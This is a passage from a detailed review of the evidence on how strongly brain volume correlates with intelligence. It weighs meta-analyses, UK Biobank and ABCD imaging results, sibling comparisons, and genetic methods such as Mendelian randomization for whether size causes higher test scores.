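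Such declines are common. Pietschnig, Siegel and colleagues (2019), in *Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous*, examined 36 results from meta-analyses in the journal *Intelligence*. About twice as many results shrank after the first study as grew. First estimates were furthest off when the first study was small and its effect was large. The team cites the link between brain volume and IQ as a real effect that was overestimated at first, unlike the "Mozart effect", a supposed gain in spatial skill from listening to music, which was most likely never real.

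In the 2022 data for healthy people, the correlation falls by about 0.05 per decade of publication. A change in tests does not seem to be the main cause, although large modern studies often have little time for each participant, and shorter tests could lower the correlation. When Pietschnig and colleagues adjusted for test quality and publication status, the decline steepened to about 0.08 per decade, though their ratings of test quality are coarse.

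There are also signs that weak results are still missing. Researchers can look for them with a funnel plot, which charts each study's correlation against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, so a shortage of small studies with weak correlations suggests that some went unpublished. One method based on funnel plots estimated that 20 results were missing and lowered the average for published healthy samples from 0.25 to 0.21. Another estimated 44 missing results and an average of 0.20.

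Two other checks, which use only the statistically significant results, gave correlations of 0.24 and 0.26 and showed no sign of bias. Published correlations were higher than unpublished ones (0.25 against 0.21), but that difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer after adjusting for test quality and year.

A funnel plot can also be lopsided because small studies are more likely to use long, accurate tests, which are expensive to give to many people. In the 2022 data, the samples with excellent tests average 66 people and those with good tests average 381. If better tests give higher correlations, small studies will have higher correlations even when no results are missing. The methods that estimated 20 and 44 missing studies cannot distinguish this effect from publication bias, so the correlations of 0.20 and 0.21 may be too low.

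Gignac and Bates had checked their 32 samples for bias and found none. One check was the p-curve, which shows how the p-values of significant results are distributed. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no true association. Most significant p-values are far below the usual limit of 0.05 when an effect is real. Many are just under it when researchers have reworked their data until something became significant. Most of the p-values in the 19 significant results were very small.

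This is good evidence that the association exists, which neither side doubts, but weaker evidence of its size, because a body of studies can exaggerate a real effect. Pietschnig and colleagues add that Gignac and Bates included unpublished results in these checks, which makes missing publications harder to detect.

### How much disagreement is left

The headline figure of 0.24 is an uncorrected average over all healthy samples and all tests, while the headline figure of 0.40 is for the best tests only, with a correction for range and a small allowance for random error in the tests. To get a comparable figure, Pietschnig and colleagues repeated the 2017 calculation on their larger collection, using healthy people, excellent tests and corrected correlations, and got 0.34. The highest of the 432 results, 0.37, comes from the same calculation with children and adolescents only, so the figure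 for adults alone must be slightly below 0.34.

The two teams' estimates for the same question differ by about 0.05. The larger collection of studies deserves more trust. The studies that Pietschnig and colleagues added had lower correlations than those Gignac and Bates used, which is what a decline effect would produce. The new figure also lies within the confidence interval of the 2017 estimate, so the older estimate was more imprecise than mistaken. Gignac and Bates were right that averaging over all tests understates the link with general intelligence.

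*Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations*, a newer synthesis dated December 2024, combines several groups of participants and reports a lower association, 0.178, between g and the total volume of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. This figure is a standardized slope, which can be read much like a correlation, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.25. The paper also reports 0.154 for the cortex's surface area and 0.073 for its average thickness. These results leave out the rest of the brain, so they cannot settle the figure for total brain volume, but they do not support one as high as 0.40.

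### Which estimate to use

The uncorrected correlation of 0.24 is the best guide to what a new study with ordinary tests and volunteers is likely to find, because it already includes the weaknesses that such a study will have. If the study is large and its tests are short, 0.19 is more realistic.

The correlation of 0.29 is more suitable for describing IQ differences across the general population, because it allows for the narrow range of people who volunteer for scans. It corresponds to about 4.4 IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume.

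Estimates of the returns to size should start from the correlation between brain volume and general intelligence, because a poor test lowers the measured correlation without changing what a larger brain can do. The natural choice is therefore 0.34, or about 0.30 if selective reporting has inflated it as much as the funnel-plot methods suggest. Each additional standard deviation of brain volume then goes with 4.5 to 5.1 more IQ points. If size caused the whole association and every doubling added the same number of points, doubling brain volume would add 38 to 43 points.

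## UK Biobank and other large imaging studies

The estimate of 0.34 rests on dozens of mostly small studies that used different scanners and tests, and some weaker results may never have been published. Researchers can avoid both problems in one large study by giving everyone the same tests and preregistering their analysis, which means publicly filing the plan before they see the results. They then can't try several analyses and report only the strongest, and others can tell if a disappointing result goes unpublished. Nave and colleagues and Cox and colleagues both preregistered analyses of UK Biobank, and their main correlations were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively.

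### Who took part

UK Biobank recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010, when they were aged 40 to 69, and later set out to scan 100,000 of them on identical machines. About 15,000 had been scanned by April 2018, when Nave and colleagues collected their data. The total has since passed 63,000, according to *Loneliness, Genetic Susceptibility, Brain Structure, and the Risk of Schizophrenia*.

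The participants are volunteers, who tend to be healthier and better educated than the population they come from. Cox and colleagues point out that those who came for a scan also tend to live in less deprived areas. Almost everyone in both analyses has European ancestry, and Cox and colleagues excluded people who reported neurological diseases.

Such a group probably varies less in ability than the country as a whole, which lowers the correlation. If the volunteers' standard deviation in ability were 90% of the national figure, for example, a correlation of 0.28 among them would correspond to about 0.30 in the general population. Neither team corrected for this.

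### Results from one short test

Nave and colleagues analysed scores on the two-minute reasoning test from 13,608 people, about 70% more than in all earlier studies combined. They used regression, which predicts scores from several factors at once, to compare people who differed in brain volume but had the same sex, age and height. They also controlled for ancestry with 40 summary measures of each person's DNA. These measures partly reflect which region a family comes from, and regions differ in living standards as well as in genes.

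With all these controls, the correlation was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22). Dropping either the ancestry measures or height raised it to 0.21. For volume including fluid, the slope is 0.14 standard deviations per 100 cubic centimeters in the article's text and 0.13 in its regression table. Either figure amounts to between a quarter and a third of a question on the reasoning test.

The square of 0.19 is 3.6%, but Nave and colleagues report that volume explains only about 2.1% of the variance in scores. The lower figure is what volume adds to a prediction that already uses the controls, and only the variation in volume that the controls don't predict can add anything. Since 2.1% is 58% of 3.6%, the figures imply that the controls predict about 42% of the variation in volume, mainly because men have larger brains. Volume varies less within one sex, so the correlation is lower (0.16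 for women and 0.15 for men), although the slope per cubic centimeter hardly changes.

Brain volume also correlated with education, at 0.12. An extra 100 cubic centimeters was associated with 0.4 more years of schooling. This correlation is probably lower than the one for reasoning because schooling depends on many things besides ability. Poor measurement can't explain the difference, since people report their qualifications almost without error.

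### Why the same cohort gives 0.18, 0.19 and 0.28

| Study | People | Measure of ability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and colleagues | 5,216 | Short reasoning test | 0.18 |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | Short reasoning test | 0.19 |
| Nave and colleagues | 7,511 | Weighted sum of four early tests | 0.18 |
| Nave and colleagues | 7,511 | Common factor of the same four tests | 0.21 |
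| Cox and colleagues | 18,426 | Common factor of the reasoning test and three newer tests | 0.28 |

Most of the gap comes from how the researchers measured ability. A score on one test reflects general intelligence, but also luck and skill at that type of question. Cox and colleagues estimated g as a latent factor, which includes only what their four tests share and so leaves out luck and most of the skill at particular types of question.

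In their model, g correlates at 0.28 with brain volume and at 0.59 with the reasoning test. If brain volume were related to the reasoning test only through g, the two should correlate at 0.28 × 0.59, or about 0.16. This largely agrees with the 0.18 and 0.19 found in the studies that used the reasoning test alone. Random error in the test scores explains only part of the gap between those figures and 0.28, since correcting for it raised Nave and colleagues' estimate to 0.25.

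Adding tests improves a measure of intelligence only if the tests are reliable. Nave and colleagues combined the reasoning test with tests of reaction time, memory for digits and memory for the positions of cards. Scores on the card test from separate sittings correlated at only about 0.21. A weighted sum of the four tests keeps much of the noise in such scores, and it correlated with brain volume no more strongly than the reasoning test alone did. Without the reasoning test, the correlation fell to 0.10.

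Cox and colleagues had better tests. Besides the symbol-matching exercise, their newer tests included completing patterns and touching numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B). Correlations between even these tests ranged from 0.30 to 0.41, though the team had predicted in its preregistered plan that all of them would exceed 0.40.

Differences in the controls explain a smaller part of the gap. Cox and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the position of the head in the scanner, but not for height, ancestry or social status. In Nave and colleagues' analysis, dropping the control for height or ancestry raised the correlation by only 0.02.

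A latent factor excludes most test error, so the correlation of 0.28 is comparable with the meta-analytic figure for the best tests. Allowing for the volunteers' narrower range of ability, it supports a value near 0.30 more than 0.34. The correlations within each sex are lower, at 0.26 for women and 0.21 for men.

### What tissue and regional measures add

Gray matter contributes most to the association. Nave and colleagues put gray matter, white matter and fluid into one equation. An extra 100 cubic centimeters of gray matter was associated with a score 0.21 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.10 for white matter and 0.08 for fluid.

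Cox and colleagues found a similar pattern with their better measure of ability. On its own, gray matter correlated with g at 0.28, and healthy white matter at 0.25. People with a lot of one usually have a lot of the other, so the standardized slopes were lower in a joint model, at 0.20 for gray matter and 0.10 for white matter. Patches of damaged white matter, which become more common with age, had a slope of about -0.10. Measures of how water moves along nerve fibers, which indicate the fibers' condition, added almost nothing.

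Their joint model explained 6.2% of the variance in g, less than the 7.6% implied by total brain volume alone. Adding measures can't lower the share explained if the people and the measure of g stay the same. The gap must therefore come from differences in data handling between the models, so the 6.2% is a poor guide to what tissue measures add. When the team split the sample at about age 63, the joint model explained 5.4% in the younger half and 13.6% in the older half, so the condition of the tissue may matter more as people age.

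Nearly every region of the brain was correlated with g, and the average correlation across regions of the cortex was 0.12. Correlations were higher in parts of the frontal lobes (up to 0.22) and in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain (about 0.20), and lower in the parietal regions toward the back (0.07 to 0.10). Both frontal and parietal regions are central to an influential theory of intelligence, so the weak parietal correlations are evidence against part of it. The thalamus, which relays signals to much of the cortex, had the highest correlation of any single structure, at about 0.25.

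Cox and colleagues then tested whether measurements of individual brain regions predict ability better than total size. They calculated the best weights for all the regions in people scanned in Manchester and applied them to people scanned in Newcastle. In Newcastle, the weighted sum correlated with g at 0.24 for cortical regions and 0.25 for structures below the cortex. Neither set of regions clearly predicted g better than total brain volume did. This pattern could reflect an effect of overall size or a general influence, such as good health in childhood, that improves the whole brain.

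Cortical volume depends on both surface area and thickness. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, separated the two in 11,289 UK Biobank participants. Each additional standard deviation of surface area was associated with 0.34 more correct answers on the reasoning test, or 0.17 standard deviations, and surface area explained 2.7% of the variance. An additional standard deviation of thickness was associated with only 0.06 more correct answers. Higher scorers therefore tend to have a larger cortical surface of roughly ordinary thickness. Patel, Parker and colleagues also found a smaller cortical surface in American children with lower cognitive ability.

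*Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent analysis of g and the cortex, covering 38,379 adults from UK Biobank and two Scottish cohorts. The December 2024 synthesis that found an association of 0.178 between g and total cortical volume appears to be an earlier version of it. Because these analyses share many UK Biobank participants, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

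### Children in the United States

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study is the largest imaging study of children. It began with nearly 11,900 American children aged about 9 to 10 at 21 sites, and its organizers tried to match the country's social makeup. This makes it a useful check on UK Biobank, whose participants are older and better off than average.

Walhovd, Fjell and colleagues (2021), in *Education and Income Show Heterogeneous Relationships to Lifespan Brain and Cognitive Differences*, combined ABCD, UK Biobank and eleven smaller cohorts, with scans of about 54,000 people. They measured intracranial volume rather than brain volume. It correlated with general cognitive ability at 0.22 in the two American cohorts, where more than 90% of the people scanned were ABCD children, and at an average of 0.15 across the European cohorts.

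Thomson, Shaw and Rakesh (2026), in *Cognitive ability in childhood predicts adolescent structural and functional brain development*, followed 10,495 ABCD children through as many as four scans, from about age 10 to 16. At every scan, children who had scored higher on initial tests of attention, memory and speed had greater cortical surface area and volume. Cortical volume fell across the group over these years, slightly faster in children with higher initial scores. This difference in rate disappeared when the model allowed change over time to follow a curve, so it may not be real.

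The general decline in cortex matters more for returns to size. Children reason better at 16 than at 10, although their cortex has shrunk. Cortical growth therefore can't explain the improvement, even if children with more cortex score higher than others of the same age.

### Original size or later shrinkage

An older adult's brain may be small because it has shrunk with age. If shrinkage also lowers test scores, it will produce a correlation between volume and scores that has nothing to do with the benefit of building a larger brain. The ABCD results make shrinkage unlikely to explain the whole correlation, because 10-year-olds have not begun to lose brain tissue to old age.

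Evidence from adults also suggests that original brain size matters. In the cohorts that Walhovd and colleagues combined, ability correlated with intracranial volume at 0.17, but with gray matter at only 0.09 among people with the same intracranial volume. Shrinkage hardly affects intracranial volume, so shrinkage can't explain much of the 0.17 correlation. The small positive slope for cerebrospinal fluid in the analysis by Nave and colleagues may also reflect original size. If two older people have the same amount of brain tissue, the one with more fluid probably had the larger brain when young.

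Royle and colleagues compared estimates of past and present brain size in 620 people aged 73. Among men, general ability correlated at 0.28 with estimated brain volume in youth and at 0.27 with current volume. Among women, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.26. The weaker correlation with volume in youth among women could mean that shrinkage matters more for them, or that thickening of the skull makes the estimate of their original brain size less accurate.

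Cox and colleagues found that the correlation between total brain volume and test scores changed little with age. It was 0.29 in the younger half of their sample and 0.31 in the older half. The correlation for gray matter rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Brain shrinkage probably contributes to the association in old age, but most of the association seems to be present earlier.

### Should researchers control for height and social status?

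Controlling for a confounder makes the slope a better estimate of the effect of size, but if ability itself influences the control variable, the adjustment can remove part of a real effect. Height and social status raise different versions of this problem.

If childhood nutrition is a confounder, controlling for height could help, because well-fed children also grow taller. However, it also discards differences in brain volume that come from genes for overall body size. If extra brain tissue helped regardless of why a person had it, a given difference in volume would still predict the same difference in test scores among people of equal height, although volume would explain less of the variance.

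Controlling for height made little difference in the analysis by Nave and colleagues, lowering the standardized slope from 0.21 to 0.19. Taller people also scored slightly higher than shorter people with the same brain volume. Height therefore seems to reflect some differences in upbringing or genes that brain volume does not, and controlling for it probably removes more confounding than real effect. In *Predicting brain volumes from anthropometric and demographic features*, another UK Biobank analysis, height helped to predict brain volume but mattered less than age and sex.

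Social status is harder to control for. Nave and colleagues left it out of their main model but included it in a separate check, which replaced the ancestry measures with place of birth and the Townsend index. This index rates a neighborhood by unemployment, overcrowding, and how many households lack a car or don't own their home. The correlation was again 0.19.

This result is only modestly reassuring. The index describes where middle-aged people live now, so it may miss much of what happened in childhood. It may also partly reflect ability, because people who do well on tests tend to get better jobs and can afford better neighborhoods. Adjusting for the index could therefore leave some confounding in place and also remove some of the real effect.

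Family income in childhood is a closer measure of the possible confounder. Tomasi and Volkow (2021), in *Associations of family income with cognition and brain structure in USA children*, studied 7,784 ABCD children. Of the social measures they compared, family income best predicted both test scores and cortical volume. They also cite a study in which young adults who had spent 3 to 41 months of early childhood in very deprived orphanages had brains 8.6% smaller than those of other adoptees. That difference is about one standard deviation of human brain volume, so a bad enough environment may affect brain size considerably.

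The correlations that Walhovd and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how much income could affect the correlation between ability and intracranial volume. In the American cohorts, income correlated with ability at 0.35 and with intracranial volume at 0.20. Holding income constant would lower the correlation between ability and volume from 0.22 to about 0.16. In the European cohorts, income correlated with ability at only 0.14 and with volume at 0.09, so holding it constant would lower the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.14. This may be why social status made no difference in UK Biobank.

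Even the American reduction of about a quarter may not be entirely due to confounding. Walhovd and colleagues point out that children inherit both genes and social class from their parents. If larger brains helped parents earn more, and those parents passed on the genes for brain size, controlling for income would remove part of a real effect. But income is an incomplete measure of a child's circumstances, so some confounding could remain after controlling for it.

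Analyses of ABCD need to handle ancestry more carefully than analyses of UK Biobank because the children in ABCD come from more varied backgrounds. Controlling for reported ethnicity lowered the correlation between family income and ability in ABCD from 0.43 to 0.28.

Marek (2026) reported that socioeconomic status had the strongest associations with brain organization in ABCD. But these associations were in sensory and motor areas, not in areas for cognition, and they followed patterns linked to sleep and stress. They don't readily explain why children with larger brains score higher.

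### Does the relationship flatten in larger brains?

If each additional bit of brain volume brought a smaller gain, test scores should level off among people with the largest brains. Neither Nave and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues report a formal test of this. Nave and colleagues remark that the relationship seems weaker at the extremes, but they base this on looking at a smoothed curve drawn through their data. The test's upper limit is unlikely to explain any weakening among people with the largest brains, because the average participant answers fewer than seven of the 13 questions correctly.

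The other large studies are less suited to the question. Cox and colleagues removed anyone more than four standard deviations from the mean. Walhovd and colleagues excluded volume outliers in much the same way and used a rank correlation, which can't distinguish a straight line from a curve that keeps rising.

A rough calculation, assuming that brain volumes follow a bell curve, puts about 2,160 of the 13,608 people more than one standard deviation above the mean. A researcher could estimate the slope among them to within about 0.09 in either direction, enough to distinguish a slope of 0.19 from zero. But only about 310 people are more than two standard deviations above the mean, and the margin for them is about 0.31, so the apparent flattening at the very top could easily be chance.

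The gentle bend of a logarithmic relationship would be harder to detect than a complete leveling off. In a sample of 13,608, the bend would be only about one and a half times the standard error of its estimate, so researchers would often miss it. They would usually detect it if all of the more than 63,000 people with scans had test scores, because it would then be about three times the standard error. The existing scans might therefore show whether the linear or the logarithmic line fits better within the human range.

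A bend in the line would still be hard to interpret, because the line's shape depends on how the test is scored. If the last few questions are much harder than the rest, equal gains in ability will produce ever smaller gains in the number of correct answers. The line would then flatten even if ability kept rising at the same rate with brain volume.

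## Siblings and genes as tests of cause

Large imaging studies precisely estimate how much test scores rise with brain volume. This estimate measures returns to size only if larger brains cause the higher scores, and not if some other factor explains both.

A fairly strong confounder could produce the whole association by itself. A factor that correlates at 0.49 with both brain volume and test scores creates a correlation of 0.24 between them (0.49 × 0.49), even if size has no effect. Based on Walhovd and colleagues' published correlations, family income among American children would create a correlation of only 0.07. Several such factors together could create a much larger one.

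### What else could link size and scores

Besides childhood nutrition, possible confounders include illness and family background. Illness can slow a child's growth and keep the child out of school. Richer and better-educated parents can offer better food, more books and better schools. Nave and colleagues warned that in a sample of mixed ancestry, differences between groups in brain size and schooling can also create a correlation.

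Genes can be confounders too. Everyone carries mildly harmful mutations, and some of these could both slow the brain's growth and make it work less well. People with fewer such mutations would then have larger brains and higher scores, even though the extra size did not raise the scores. Such mutations might also explain why people still differ genetically in brain size and intelligence after so much natural selection, a question that Miller and Penke take from evolutionary genetics. Millidge also uses mutations to explain human differences.

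Mate choice could have the same effect. Lee and Morris (2025) give the example of people with higher IQs preferring taller partners, a pattern geneticists call cross-assortative mating. After some generations, people who carry genes for a high IQ will also tend to carry genes for height, even if no gene affects both. Brain size and intelligence could become linked in the same way if intelligent people and people with large brains tended to marry each other.

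Statistical controls like those in UK Biobank remove only the confounders that researchers have measured, but comparing siblings also removes many others.

### How a sibling comparison works

Researchers subtract one sibling's brain volume from the other's, do the same with their test scores, and check whether the two differences correlate across many pairs. Full siblings have the same ancestry and usually grow up in the same home. Any influence that raises or lowers both siblings' values equally cancels out in the subtraction.

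Sibling comparisons also control for mate choice. A parent carries two copies of each stretch of DNA and passes on one at random. Suppose a mother has one copy that enlarges the brain and, on a different chromosome, one copy that raises IQ. A child who inherits the first is no more likely than a brother or sister to inherit the second. So although cross-assortative mating can link the two traits across a population, it can't make the larger-brained sibling score higher.

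Some confounders remain in sibling comparisons. A difficult birth or a serious infection could affect both brain size and test scores in one sibling but not the other. Inheriting more harmful mutations could do the same, because random inheritance can separate the effects of distant genes but not two effects of the same gene. Siblings also influence each other. If the abler one helps the other with schoolwork, their scores will move closer together and the comparison will understate the effect of size.

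Errors in test scores are a bigger problem when comparing siblings than when comparing unrelated people. Siblings share much of the real variation in scores, so subtracting one sibling's score from the other's removes that shared part but leaves the random error in both. If a test has a reliability of 0.90 and siblings' scores correlate at 0.50, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.80.

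### The sibling studies of 2000 and 2019

In *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues (2000) compared 36 pairs of siblings on a varied set of mental tests. They described the within-family correlations between brain measurements and general ability as "essentially zero". But they found moderate correlations between the volume of the prefrontal area, at the front of the brain, and scores on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. They concluded that influences other than genes contribute to the usual association between brain size and ability, and that the direct biological link might be quite small.

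With 36 pairs, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about -0.33 to 0.33, so the true correlation could have been as high as most estimates for unrelated people. When Schoenemann and colleagues wrote, the average correlation in MRI studies was about 0.4, and their study had roughly a two-thirds chance of detecting a correlation that high. Their result was reasonable evidence against a within-family correlation of 0.4 but provided little evidence about lower values.

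Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, used much larger samples. Among 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study that includes many twins and siblings, the within-family correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.18. In a Minnesota study of 2,698 people, the within-family correlation between head circumference and intelligence was 0.19. Both figures include a correction for measurement error.

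Both correlations had p-values below 0.001, so each estimate must be at least 3.3 times its standard error. The 95% confidence intervals can therefore be no wider than about 0.07 to 0.29 for brain volume and 0.08 to 0.30 for head circumference.

Schoenemann and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of this size. With 36 pairs, a correlation is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.33. If the true correlation is 0.18, the sample correlation will exceed that threshold about 18% of the time, or slightly less often once test error has weakened it. A study would need about 240 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The two studies' results are also compatible, because the gap between zero and 0.18 is about one standard error of the smaller study.

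The larger study deserves far more weight. Its results make it very unlikely that family income, ancestry or mate choice explains the whole association. They do not rule out other explanations, such as a difference in health between siblings or genes that affect brain size and ability separately.

### Genetic correlation

Mitchell, Cuellar-Partida and colleagues (2020) write in *Educational attainment polygenic scores are associated with cortical total surface area* that twin studies have found the link between brain size and intelligence to be almost entirely genetic. Twin researchers can check whether one twin's brain size predicts the other twin's test score. If the prediction is more accurate for identical twins than for fraternal twins, who share only about half of the DNA that varies between people, genes probably contribute to the link.

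Geneticists can now study the same question in unrelated people. A genome-wide association study tests up to several million sites in the genome, one at a time, for a correlation with a trait. The DNA variants at those sites usually have tiny effects, so these studies need very large samples. With results for two traits, researchers can estimate the genetic correlation, which measures how closely the genetic effects on one trait match those on the other. It is 1 if the effects are proportional across the genome and zero if they are unrelated.

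*Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci* reports a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, based on brain volume data from 47,316 people and intelligence data from 269,867. *General dimensions of human brain morphometry inferred from genome‐wide association data* reports a similar correlation of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.29) between an overall dimension of the volumes of 83 brain regions and a genetic version of g based on seven mental tests. Smaller networks of regions gave nearly the same results, so the genetic overlap doesn't seem to be confined to one part of the brain.

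Brain volume has a higher genetic correlation with education than with intelligence test scores. Lee and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.41 between intracranial volume and years of schooling. *Shared genetic aetiology between cognitive functions and physical and mental health* reports correlations in UK Biobank of 0.44 for education and 0.25 for the short reasoning test. Schooling depends on family circumstances and personality as well as ability, so the figures near 0.24 are the relevant ones for intelligence. A correlation of 0.24 means that genetic differences in brain volume predict only about 6% of the genetic variation in intelligence, so most genes that affect intelligence must do so in some other way.

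A genetic correlation can be converted into a slope by assuming that the genetic overlap arises only because brain size affects intelligence. The standardized slope is then

slope = genetic correlation × √(heritability of intelligence ÷ heritability of brain volume)

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that genetic differences account for. If it were 50% for intelligence and 80% for brain volume, a genetic correlation of 0.24 would imply a slope of 0.19, and one of 0.21 would imply 0.17. These are close to the sibling estimate of 0.18. But treating these slopes as the effect of brain volume on intelligence could overstate that effect, because genes that raise both traits by separate routes would also contribute to the genetic correlation.

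Family circumstances can also distort genome studies. Parents pass on genes and create the home, so a variant that makes parents better teachers may seem to make their children cleverer. Lee and Morris describe a study that allowed for this by comparing children with their own parents. With that comparison, a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many variants, predicted a child's IQ about 80% as strongly as without it. The distortion is larger for education, where variants have effects about 40% smaller among siblings than among unrelated people. Such distortion is another reason to be careful with the genetic correlation of 0.41.

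### Looking for a direction in the genetic data

A genetic correlation is the same in both directions, but a causal effect should make the effects of genetic variants asymmetric. If larger brains raise intelligence, every variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence at least a little. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could improve the connections between neurons instead.

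Lee and Morris show this pattern in the data used to estimate the genetic correlation of 0.24. The brain-volume study found 24 variants with clear effects on volume, and all 24 affected intelligence in the same direction. If the variants were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 17 million tries. Of the 243 variants with clear effects on intelligence, only 151, or 62%, affected brain volume in the same direction.

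Part of this contrast may come from sample size. Researchers estimated the effects on intelligence from almost six times as many people as they used for brain volume. Small true effects on volume would often appear with the wrong sign in the smaller sample, which would push the 62% down toward the 50% expected by chance. The perfect agreement among the 24 variants is harder to dismiss, but Lee and Morris acknowledge that it weakens as larger studies of brain size add more variants.

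One of those larger studies, *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume*, covers 79,174 people and identifies 64 variants. It links some of them to genes involved in skull and head development, including one that affects the early fusion of the skull's plates. A variant that acts mainly on bone might change intracranial volume with little effect on the brain's abilities. This could be one reason the agreement weakens.

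### The latent causal variable model

Lee and colleagues tested for the uneven pattern across the whole genome with the latent causal variable model. The model assumes that one unobserved variable, with its own genetic influences, produces all of the genetic correlation between two traits, and it estimates how much of each trait's genetic variation that variable accounts for. If the variable accounts for all the genetic variation in brain size but only some of that in education, it behaves like brain size itself, as it would if size had a causal effect on education.

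The result, called the genetic causality proportion, is 1 if the first trait is fully causal in this sense, 0 if the pattern is symmetrical and -1 if the second trait is fully causal. For intracranial volume and years of education, Lee and colleagues estimated it at 0.72, with a p-value below 0.001.

Under the model's equations, a genetic correlation of 0.41 and a causality proportion of 0.72 imply that the unobserved variable accounts for about 78% of the genetic variation in intracranial volume and 22% of that in education. The proportion does not mean that 72% of the association is causal. With the same genetic correlation, a proportion of 1 would give shares of 100% and 17%, and a proportion of zero would give 41% for both. The estimate is therefore much closer to what a causal effect of brain size would produce than to a symmetrical overlap.

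The model can still give the wrong answer if its assumption of a single unobserved variable is false. Some genes might affect brain size and education through general growth, others through the health of blood vessels, and others through the parents' behavior. Causation might also run in both directions. Even if there is only one such variable, it need not be brain size. A process in early brain development that strongly affects size and also improves the brain in other ways would produce much the same result.

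This test also relied on genome studies of head size that included only about 10,000 people, far fewer than later ones, and its outcome was education instead of intelligence. *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* cites later work by Grasby and colleagues, which used both this model and Mendelian randomization, as evidence that brain structure influences both intelligence and education. But Lee and Morris cite the same team's work as evidence that the one-way pattern weakened, so not all the newer data strengthen the causal case.

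### Mendelian randomization

Mendelian randomization treats inherited genetic variants as if they were randomly assigned, as in an experiment. Suppose people with a certain variant have brains that are 0.05 standard deviations larger and test scores that are 0.01 standard deviations higher. If the variant affects scores only by enlarging the brain, one standard deviation of brain size raises scores by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.20 standard deviations. Researchers repeat the calculation for many variants and combine the estimates.

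The method rests on three assumptions:

- The variants really do affect brain size. Strong results in a large genome study make this likely.
- The variants are unrelated to confounders. Differences in ancestry, mate choice and the effects of parents' genes on the home can violate this, unless researchers compare siblings or compare children with their parents.
- The variants affect test scores only through brain size. A gene that enlarges the brain and separately improves the signals between neurons violates this. Geneticists call such separate effects horizontal pleiotropy.

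The last assumption is the most doubtful for brain size. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci* lists 92 genes shared between brain volume and intelligence, mainly in signaling pathways that control cell growth. Such genes could easily affect how a brain works as well as its size.

*Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* applies the method to infants. Variants that gave babies larger heads were associated with higher intelligence test scores, while variants for birth weight and birth length showed no evidence of an effect. This counts against the idea that a larger body or better fetal nutrition explains the association. Reverse causation is also unlikely, because schooling can't affect head size in infancy. But the paper's conclusion that the effect is independent of environmental factors is too strong, since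 variants that parents share with their children may also affect the home environment.

Larger samples won't solve the problem of pleiotropy. The 64 variants for intracranial volume explain 5.0% of its variance. Combined with intelligence data from about 270,000 people, they should allow an estimate of the slope to within about 0.02 in either direction. That estimate would be far more precise than those from the sibling studies, but it would be just as precise if the variants affected intelligence by a route other than brain volume. *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume* includes a similar warning about its own results for Parkinson's disease, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and neuroticism. The variants may affect these conditions, or they may correlate closely with a confounder.

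### How much genetic influence passes through brain size

A mediation analysis estimates how much of the link between certain genes and test scores passes through brain size. *A Polygenic Score for Higher Educational Attainment is Associated with Larger Brains* (Elliott, Belsky and colleagues, 2019) reports such an analysis for four groups of people of European descent, three of which also appear in the 2022 meta-analysis. The team calculated each person's polygenic score for education because it predicted test performance better than the polygenic scores for intelligence then available.

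| Sample | People | Polygenic score and test score | Brain volume and test score | Polygenic score and brain volume | Part passing through brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 5,691 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Dunedin Study, New Zealand | 596 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Brain Genomics Superstruct Project, US | 1,163 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Duke Neurogenetics Study, US | 515 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
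| All four combined | 7,965 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Elliott and colleagues estimated how much of the polygenic score's effect passes through brain volume by comparing the effect before and after holding volume constant. In the combined data, the effect dropped by 0.01 from a total of 0.18, or about 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.00 to 0.02, so the share could be anywhere from about zero to about 11%.

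The correlations were generally weaker in the two American groups, which were mostly university students. When the team restricted the UK Biobank sample to people with high test scores, its correlations fell by a third to a half, so the students' narrow range of ability probably explains much of the difference.

Other studies also find only a weak link between polygenic scores and brain size. Mitchell and colleagues studied 1,097 young Australians and 723 young Americans, and found that a newer polygenic score for education explained 0.6% of the variance in intracranial volume, a correlation of about 0.08. The score explained 1.6% of the variance in cortical surface area and was not associated with average cortical thickness. *Genetic variation underlying cognition and its relation with neurological outcomes* reports a corresponding slope of 0.05 for intracranial volume, using a polygenic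 score for cognitive ability.

The figure of 6% would be small even if brain size caused its whole correlation of 0.20 with test scores, because the polygenic score is only weakly linked to brain volume. A polygenic score one standard deviation higher goes with a brain 0.06 standard deviations larger, which would raise test scores by 0.06 × 0.20, or 0.012 standard deviations. That is about 7% of the polygenic score's total association of 0.18 with test scores. The 6% therefore doesn't measure how much of the correlation between brain size and test scores is causal. The analysis shows that genes for education mostly affect test scores by routes other than brain size, which is compatible with a strong effect of size, a weak one or none.

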